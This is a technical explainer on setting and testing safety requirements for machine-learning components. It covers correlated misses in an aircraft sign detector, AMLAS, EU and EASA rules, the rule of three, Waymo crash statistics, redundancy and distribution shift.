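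The term $p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$ is the probability of one particular pattern with $i$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the patterns. Seven misses can fall among twelve images in 792 patterns. At $p = 0.1$, each pattern has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so together they have a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the cases with eight or more misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit. The failure probability reaches the limit when $p$ is about 12.4%.

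Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% on the test set, which is a recall of at least 90%, and allows the network a true miss rate of up to 12.4%. The gap allows for error in estimating the true rate from a finite test set. Every image in this analysis contains a sign, so accuracy and recall are equal here.

The permitted miss rate is as high as 12.4% almost entirely because the system votes across several images. A system that relied on a single image would need a recall of 99.98% to meet the same limit. If the failure were rated major instead of minor, the limit would fall a hundredfold to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the permitted miss rate would only halve, to about 6.2%.

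Even assuming independence, the required error rate depends on the formula. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead and got a permitted miss rate of 19%, with 5 detections needed for a confirmation. In Pai's formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

### Misses that come together

Errors are independent if missing the sign in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely. That is unlikely to hold here, because twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light from almost the same angle. The network has no memory and no randomness, so it gives identical outputs for identical images. If something about the scene causes the network to miss the sign once, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later.

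Suppose that in 1% of approaches glare from a low sun hides the sign in all twelve images, and that in the other 99% the network misses 9% of images, independently. The average miss rate is

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.09 \approx 0.099$$

Recall is just over 90%, so the network passes. But the system fails in every approach with glare, so its failure probability is at least 1%, or 50 times the limit. To stay within the limit, such glare would have to occur in fewer than about one approach in 5,700. At that frequency it would lower average recall by less than 0.02 percentage points, far too little to notice in the score.

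A complete loss of view isn't necessary. The limit also fails if the network does well in half of the approaches and moderately badly in the rest:

| How the misses fall | Recall per image | Probability of failing to confirm a sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% missed in every approach, independently | 90% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | One quarter |
| 2% missed in half of approaches, 18% in the other half | 90% | 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 times |
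| All missed in 1% of approaches, 9% in the rest | 90.1% | 1 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| All missed in 10% of approaches, none in the rest | 90% | 1 × 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

The failure probability varies by a factor of 2,000 while recall hardly moves.

Pai assumes that the camera captures the scene faithfully, which may rule out glare. But a faded sign, or one half hidden behind a parked vehicle, would have the same effect even with a perfect camera. Glare is still more worrying because it can dazzle the pilot at the same moment, and the failure counts as minor only because the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway.

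### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai states that the images form a correlated series and that the network's outputs are not independent. The main defence of using the binomial formula is that it serves only to write the requirements, and engineers must not use it again to show that a product meets them. Instead, they must test the product on realistic, correlated image sequences against all ten requirements Pai derives. One of these is the original limit, a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which the detector with the glare problem would fail even though it would pass on recall.

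That answers the objection if someone runs the test, but it loses much of the recall figure's appeal. A team can label thousands of single images fairly easily, whereas checking the original limit directly takes a very large number of complete approaches to signs.

Pai also argues, less convincingly, that the requirements meet the safety target because they are derived mathematically from it, and that random misses fall between a perfect network and a consistently wrong one. Both points are true, but the derivation assumes independent misses, and a real network can do worse than one that misses at random. All four detectors in the table meet the recall requirement, but three exceed the limit.

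Another of the ten requirements comes closer to addressing the problem. It caps the proportion of misses within a set of 12 images at 0.187, which allows two misses but not three. An approach with glare would exceed this cap, but a good detector could also exceed it. If the cap applies to every set, a network with independent misses at a rate of 10% would exceed it in about 11% of approaches, even though its failure probability is only a quarter of the limit.

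Engineers would do better to use the recall figure during development, when they want quick feedback on each new version, and to base the safety argument on results from whole approaches. Breaking those results down by light, weather and the condition of the sign would show where the misses cluster.

### The false alarms left out

The derivation covers only scenes with a no-entry sign and assumes that nothing else in them could be mistaken for one. A network that output "sign" for every image, the opposite of the fault detector that never raises an alarm, would have a recall of 100% and satisfy every requirement.

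Pai's fault tree includes alerts with no sign present, but the derivation assigns the whole allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. As a next step, Pai suggests a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

A rough calculation shows why the omission matters. If the network wrongly sees a sign in 5% of empty images, and these errors are independent, the chance of six or more false detections in a set of 12 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That chance is small, but empty scenes are far more common than signs. A ten-minute taxi at ten images a second contains 500 separate sets of 12, so the crew would get a false alert in about one taxi operation in 180.

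Lowering the number of detections needed from 6 to 5 would reduce the probability of missing a sign from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ at a miss rate of 10%. But false alerts would rise to about one taxi operation in 11, and a crew that hears them that often may stop reacting. An evaluation based only on missed signs would favor the change. The true rate of false alerts might be much higher, because false detections also cluster. A billboard that resembles a sign, for example, could fool the network in all twelve images.

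### From system requirements to model requirements

A formula like Pai's gives a number for one kind of error. Someone must still decide which errors matter and in what conditions, and justify the number. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) sets out a process for doing this. The process produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and the first two turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.

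In the first stage, engineers use the safety requirements for the whole system to work out what the learned component has to do. They state these requirements without mentioning machine learning or any metric. They also account for other safeguards, since a second sensor or an attentive human, such as the pilot in the braking example, may reduce what they need from the model.

In the second stage, they turn that statement into properties that testers can measure on the model itself. Hawkins and colleagues call for two kinds in every case, performance and robustness. Robustness means that the model keeps working when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data. For a car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing, their examples run roughly as follows:

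| Kind of requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| For the component | When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
| Model performance | Locate the specified feature to within 5 pixels in each frame |
| Model performance | Identify any person present in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Model robustness | Perform as required across the defined range of lighting conditions |
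| Model robustness | Identify a person whatever their pose |

In the aircraft example, glare would come under robustness. A requirement with its own pass mark, that the detector work at every sun angle the aircraft will meet, would catch a failure that average recall doesn't show. The requirement would also shape the data, because Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to specify which conditions the training and test images must cover.

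The team must then check that the model requirements are right, usually through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them and seeing whether it behaves safely. For the aircraft, they could simulate a detector with exactly 90% recall. The requirement would look adequate if they scattered the misses at random, so the check is useful only if they also try clustered misses.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model's risk usually can't be measured directly, so developers have to use stand-ins such as the number of true positives. Errors of the same kind can also differ greatly in their consequences. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less harmful than reading it as 70. They warn that over-reliance on one measure is likely to produce systems that pass their acceptance tests but still behave in unintended ways.

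AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, from regulation or from experts in the field, and gives no formula for deriving a figure like 0.93 from it. The 0.93 example also shows how easily the word "accuracy" can mislead. If fewer than 7% of frames contain a person, a component that never reports anybody would pass, so the requirement only makes sense if it refers to recall.

Pai's arithmetic and the AMLAS process therefore complement each other, although Pai's arithmetic applies only to a yes/no detector with a simple vote. AMLAS focuses on supervised models trained before deployment, and a later adaptation, AMLAS-RL, extends it to learned controllers.

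### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers most industries, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

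The article sets no minimum and prescribes no metric, so a provider has to judge what level is appropriate for the system's purpose and be ready to defend that judgement. An airline would learn little from the declaration alone, because "90% recall per image" would truthfully describe all four detectors in the earlier table, including the one that fails to confirm one sign in ten. It would learn more from the failure rate per sign, the conditions in which testers measured it and the number of false alerts per taxi operation.

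Providers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

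Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, a classification that can make a system high-risk. A system that only assists users or adds convenience no longer qualifies. The no-entry warning would probably still qualify because, although it assists pilots, its purpose is to keep aircraft out of dangerous places.

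### Proposed rules for aviation

Article 15 will affect aircraft manufacturers only indirectly. The 2026 regulation adds a paragraph to several articles of the EU's main aviation law, requiring those who write the detailed rules for AI safety components to take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15. Aviation authorities keep their existing certification and enforcement procedures, according to a recital quoted in an unofficial guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

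The detailed rules do not exist yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

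EASA has also been developing technical guidance in a series of concept papers, which are not binding either. It published the latest, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

All this material expects a manufacturer to justify its performance figures as well as state them. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for evidence, clearly linked to the safety assessment, that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

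The concept papers go further by asking for quantifiable bounds on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and for evidence that its behaviour is stable across all of its operating conditions, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps anywhere in those conditions. The paper suggests dividing them into small cells to check how much data each contains and how stably the model behaves there.

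Such a grid could expose the glare problem, because approaches into a low sun would have their own cells. But it works only if somebody thought to include the sun's angle among the conditions, and the number of cells grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with five levels each make nearly 10 million cells.

Pai expects future rules to require manufacturers to tie model metrics to safety targets, and regulators have already proposed such a requirement. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, informed by Pai's work, is writing an industry standard that may supply the missing guidance on how to do this. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists the standard as ED-324, with an open consultation in 2025. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), and the committee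 aimed to publish it on 31 December.

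## How much testing a low failure rate needs

A manufacturer that has derived a limit on failures, such as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per no-entry sign, still has to show that its system stays within it. For the sign detector, testing can show this in about 15,000 encounters with signs. For the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that regulators allow for catastrophic failures, the same method would take one aircraft about 340,000 years.

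### Measured rates and confidence intervals

The pedestrian detector in the report's first example missed 10 of the 100 pedestrians in its test set. On another 100 pedestrians from the same roads it might have missed 7 or 14, so its 10% miss rate is only an estimate of the rate in long-term use. The 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate, runs from about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 misses in 10,000 pedestrians, the estimate would still be 10%, but the interval would narrow to between 9.4% and 10.6%.

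The 95% describes the method of calculation. If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, as *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, explains. The interval accounts only for random variation in the test sample. Wrong labels, or test images unlike those the detector will process in use, can put the true rate far outside it.

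### The rule of three

For a safety limit, only the upper end of the range matters. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each test and the tests are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ tests without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

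The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Solving for $p$ gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ independent tests without a failure. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time.

| Limit | Failure-free testing required | In practice |
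|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per test | 300 tests | An afternoon, for many systems |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 sign encounters | 7,500 flights with two signs each |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | One aircraft for about 340,000 years |

These are minimum figures. If testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, the sign detector needs about 23,700 encounters, or about 31,500 if they tolerate two.

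A good system can easily fail the shorter test. A sign detector that fails on one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit, has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the limit. Manufacturers therefore have to beat the limit by a large margin or run a much longer test.

The encounters also have to be independent. Driving past one sign 15,000 times on a clear afternoon would show very little about other signs, or about the same sign at dusk.

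### Pai's 26,393 images

Pai gives a different sample size for the same detector, 26,393 images, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. This theorem limits the chance that an average measured on a sample lies far from the true average. For $n$ independent images, a true miss rate $R$ and a measured rate $\hat{R}$, it states that

$$\Pr\big(|R - \hat{R}| > \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

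Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, the largest error the tester will accept. Call the permitted chance of exceeding it $\delta$. Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For the tolerance, Pai takes half the gap between the required 10% miss rate and the permitted 12.4%, or 0.012. Pai sets $\delta$ at 0.001, in proportion to the safety objective, although the two numbers mean different things: $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a misleading test set, and the objective limits failures in flight. With these values,

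$$n \ge \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.012^2} = \frac{7.6009}{0.000288} \approx 26{,}393$$

Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images needed. Pai calls the figure pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with fixed limits, whatever its distribution. Pai suggests the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need only about 6,800 images at a miss rate of 10%.

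A successful test on 26,393 images supports the claim that the network's average miss rate per image is close to the measured rate. The 15,000 encounters support a claim about how often the whole system fails to confirm a sign, and that claim requires only that the approaches be independent of one another. Estimating the system's failure rate from the image test instead requires the binomial formula, which makes the doubtful assumption that misses are independent.

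Testing on images may not require fewer approaches. A strict tester would take one frame from each approach to keep the images independent, and so would need 26,393 approaches. That is more than enough to check the original limit directly.

Hoeffding's inequality is also poorly suited to rare failures. Using it to estimate the failure rate per sign to within 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence would require 46 million encounters, about 3,000 times as many as the rule of three requires.

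### Why testing alone cannot reach 10⁻⁹

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would fail about once in 10 billion hours. On average, one test computer would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 computers tested in parallel would run for 114 years before one failed.

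They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the returns diminish. Frequent faults show up early, and fixing the rare ones that remain improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a strict tester has to start counting again after each one. Retraining a neural network makes this problem worse, because it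 can change the output for any image.

Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that someone with no prior knowledge who sees a system run perfectly for some period should give it an even chance of running for the same period again before it fails. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the chance of another thousand is even. Their reasoning is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a stated belief and updates it with evidence, but they find that classical confidence bounds usually agree to within a factor of ten.

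Both papers concern conventional software, but this part of their argument considers only the program's inputs and outputs, so it also applies to a neural network. Engineers also cannot dismiss the target as absurd. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

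IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Robotaxi mileage

Road deaths are rare per mile, which makes self-driving cars a good test of the argument. Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.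 They concluded that test-driving could not establish safety before release.

Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the smallest of those figures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The approximate counts follow from its published rates and reductions:

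| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Is the difference clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | Yes, 95% fewer |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployment | 9 | 13 | No |
| Deaths alone | No separate figure | About 3, at the 2013 US rate | No |

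Three serious crashes are enough to show a rate below that of human drivers. Over that distance, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. Waymo's nine head-on crashes don't show a clear difference, because they are compatible with averages from about 4 to 17, a range that includes the 13 expected from human drivers.

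Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. In June, its total was just short of the 275 million miles it would have needed even with no deaths. It drives millions of miles a week, so it will have passed that distance since, but each death increases the distance required.

How far a fleet needs to drive depends on how much safer its cars are than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that distribution. It makes little difference to the 11 billion miles, over which they would expect about 100 deaths, but a large difference for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's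 formula gives about 180 million miles, which is too low, because even perfect cars would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, slightly more than twice Waymo's total in June.

The evidence on injuries is strong but has some limits. The total combines many versions of Waymo's software, and the company says that splitting it up would weaken the statistics. A new release could therefore be worse than the average of earlier ones without changing the total much. Analysts also caution that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Human crash records are less complete than Waymo's. Waymo corrects for unreported human crashes when it compares all injuries but not when it compares serious injuries, so the serious-injury comparison probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

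Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release still holds, because Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers, after it had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough. Waymo describes the crash figures as a retrospective check on that decision.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not account for anything engineers knew before the test, but conservative Bayesian inference can use some of that knowledge. An assessor states a limited prior belief, and the calculation then uses the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits that belief.

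Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the system will never fail. If that belief is wrong, the least favourable case is a failure rate just above the limit $p^*$, because a system like that is the most likely to pass a test it ought to fail. After $n$ tests without failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

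With a prior belief $\theta$ of 90%, the sign detector needs about 3,700 failure-free encounters for 95% confidence, instead of 15,000. With $\theta$ at 50%, it needs 14,700, so the prior belief barely reduces the testing. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even a 90% prior leaves 750 million hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that, for extreme targets, the assessor has to be nearly convinced before the test begins.

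It can be reasonable to believe that a short program will never fail if engineers have checked it line by line. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this belief is ever reasonable for a neural network, because people find failures in them too easily.

If the assessor is instead 90% sure before testing that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit, about 4,200 clean encounters would be required. Being 90% sure only that the rate is below the limit would not help, because the least favourable distribution would then put the good systems exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it, where no amount of testing could tell them apart.

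A strong prior belief about a network is hard to justify, and a developer's record is weak support for one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, ten successes in ten projects still leave a one in twelve chance that the next project will miss its target, even if all the projects are alike. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose building the prior from tests of the network itself. They check how stable its outputs are when inputs change slightly, then weight the results by the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. The prior is therefore reliable only if the profile is accurate.

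### Concentrating tests on dangerous cases

Most approaches to a sign are easy, and we learn little from testing them. Suppose the detector fails only when the sun is low, which happens in 1% of approaches. To keep the overall failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴, it must fail in fewer than 2% of those low-sun approaches. By the rule of three, 150 low-sun approaches without a failure would show that.

The hundredfold reduction in testing assumes that engineers know how common the dangerous condition is and that the detector never fails in other conditions. If the sun is low in 3% of approaches, the same 150 tests show only that the overall failure rate is below 6 × 10⁻⁴, three times the limit. The 150 tests also do not cover the other conditions. Mechanical engineers can often defend an assumption like the second one, because a beam that holds under twice its normal load will also hold under less.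 Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such measure of stress, and that unexpected combinations of ordinary events cause its failures.

Waymo has used this approach for deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the mistakes people make, but human crashes include no examples of mistakes that only the software would make.

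Simulation can also run tests faster. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could demonstrate their target in about 16 months. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so simulation saves no time unless the simulator runs faster than real time.

### Redundancy

If a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. Engineers could test each system on 30,000 obstacles and multiply the two miss rates, instead of testing the pair on 300 million.

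The failure rate of a system with redundant programs depends on whether the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, where each program fails once in a million runs. With one run a second, independent failures would bring the system down about once in 100 million hours. If the programs fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours, which is a million times more often.

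In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothing at night is harder for every camera-based network. Adding radar should help because it does not rely on light, though heavy rain could still affect both sensors.

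Engineers cannot avoid the problem by testing whether programs fail independently. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, even if that rate is a thousand times higher than it would be if they failed independently. At low failure rates, engineers have to base the case for independence on physical differences between the parts.

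Bensalem and colleagues propose pairing a neural network with a different component, a runtime monitor that compares each input with past cases and rejects those that resemble earlier mistakes. A monitor that rejected every input would be safe but useless. For a practical monitor, developers again have to estimate an error rate from samples.

### Variation between training runs

Reinforcement learning adds a second source of uncertainty. Training starts from random settings and involves random exploration, so running the same code twice produces different policies. Supervised training also varies, but in reinforcement learning the policy's actions determine what it learns from next, so a small early difference can grow.

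Suppose engineers train the delivery robot five times and test each policy on 1,000 trips. The average accrued rewards are 6.0, 5.8, 6.1, 5.9 and 1.2, with an overall mean of 5.0. More trips would make each of the five averages more precise without showing how often training goes wrong. For $K$ runs with $m$ trips each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trips}}}{K\,m}$$

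Only more training runs reduce the first term. If the engineers treated all 5,000 trips as independent and used the spread from the earlier delivery example, they would report 5.0 ± 0.13. The five run averages instead give an interval of 5.0 ± 2.6, which is still rough because five numbers with one outlier don't follow a bell curve.

Researchers often train between three and ten policies and plot the mean with a shaded band. The band may show the standard deviation, the standard error or a confidence interval. With five runs, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so a reader who does not know which one the band shows can badly misjudge the spread. Listing every run's result avoids this and would also show the 1.2.

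The uncertainty that matters depends on the claim. A company that deploys one fixed policy needs to test that policy, and failures of other policies from the same training process are irrelevant. If it picked the best of five, it should test that policy on new trips, since part of its lead was probably luck. A company that plans to retrain needs evidence about the training process, and a few runs provide very weak evidence. If all five of five runs are good, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that go wrong is 45%. If all ten of ten are good, the bound is still 26%.

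## When test cases differ from the cases met in operation

A larger test narrows the confidence interval around a score, but the score describes only the kinds of cases in the test. A detector tested mostly by day can be much less accurate in service if it often runs at night.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Divide the cases into conditions, such as day and night. If condition $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the cases and the model has accuracy $a_c$ in that condition, then

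$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c w_c\, a_c$$

Suppose a pedestrian detector has an accuracy of 99% by day and 79% at night. On a test set with 5% night images, it scores

$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 79\% = 98\%$$

A delivery company then installs it in vans that do half their driving at night:

$$0.5 \times 99\% + 0.5 \times 79\% = 89\%$$

The error rate has risen from 2% to 11% although the model has not changed. If the testers had published separate accuracy figures for day and night, the company could have weighted them by its own mix of scenes and predicted the 89% accuracy. Even then, the 79% accuracy at night would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, because a test set of 1,000 images would include only 50 night scenes.

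New weights give the right answer only if the accuracy within each condition stays the same. With primes for the values in service, the total change is

$$\sum_c w'_c a'_c - \sum_c w_c a_c = \sum_c (w'_c - w_c)\,a_c + \sum_c w'_c\,(a'_c - a_c)$$

The term with $w'_c - w_c$ is the effect of the different mix, and it accounts for all 9 points in the example. The term with $a'_c - a_c$ is nonzero when cases within a condition become harder, for instance if the testers photographed lit streets and the vans drive on unlit ones. Reweighting can't correct for that, so someone has to test on unlit streets.

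Researchers call these differences distribution shift. According to the National Academies committee, traditional machine learning assumes that inputs come from a single, unchanging distribution, and its algorithms fail when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real applications.

### Changed inputs

Even a careful copy of a test set can differ enough from the original to lower a model's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, by taking images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

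Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images, so how strictly people filter the photographs can change accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Random variation was too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 new images give a margin of about one point. The newest models also lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular images in the old test sets.

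Developers can watch for shift by comparing incoming data with the training data. The Safety Critical Systems Club cautions that the two can differ statistically with no effect on performance, or match statistically even though the meaning of the data has changed. For example, if a sensor's readings are spread symmetrically around zero, reversing the sign of every reading leaves the distribution unchanged.

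### Subgroups that the labels do not record

Testers can report separate scores for day and night only if somebody recorded the time of day, and often the data doesn't include the condition that matters.

Researchers study this problem with Waterbirds, a set of images that show water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. Most birds in the training images have the matching background. The labels give only the type of bird, so a model can score well on average while failing on water birds over land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

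Kumar's remedy does not need group labels. After training, the developer disturbs every training image in the same way and checks which outputs change. Outputs rarely flip for typical images, which the model classifies by a shared rule, but flip far more often for exceptions, which it has learned one by one. Using the images whose outputs flipped to rebalance the training data raised accuracy in the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

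That recovers most of the possible gain, but Kumar could measure it only because Waterbirds includes background labels. A hospital without comparable labels could apply the method but could not check how well the model then performed for the patients it served worst.

### Features that work only in the collected data

The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut, and MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives a medical example of one. If one hospital's X-rays carry a marking that happens to correlate with a disease, a model may learn the marking and miss the disease at a hospital that does not use the marking. Held-out X-rays from the first hospital would not expose the problem, because they carry the marking too.

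*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures the effect on synthetic data in which shape determines the label and colour only correlates with it. When colour agreed with the label in 98% of the training examples, training accuracy approached 99%. When the colours were reversed, accuracy fell to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout, so a developer comparing the two models on data like the training set would have picked the wrong one. A complete reversal is harsher than most real changes, since a hospital is more likely to stop using a marking than to start putting it on healthy patients.

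If developers suspect a shortcut, they can collect data that breaks it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on cows in pasture and camels in the desert. Such a model needs some pictures of cows on sand. For shortcuts that nobody suspects, the National Academies committee points to tools that highlight the parts of an image that led to each output, but inspecting the results takes people a lot of work.

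It would be cheaper to estimate accuracy from new data without labelling it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that attempt this and finds that they fail when subgroups involve strong shortcuts, which is when a developer would most need a warning. On other subgroups they did fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

### Wrong labels

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the labels in a yes/no test set are wrong, at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ then scores

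$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,(1-a)$$

If 3% of test labels are wrong at random, a model that is 99% accurate scores about 96%. Such errors lower the measured accuracy of good models but don't change their ranking.

Mistakes that the labellers and the model share are more dangerous, because they raise the score. If labellers overlook pedestrians in dark clothing and the detector does too, each miss is scored as correct. Some cases also have no obvious label. The Safety Critical Systems Club asks whether a person walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and two labellers could easily disagree.

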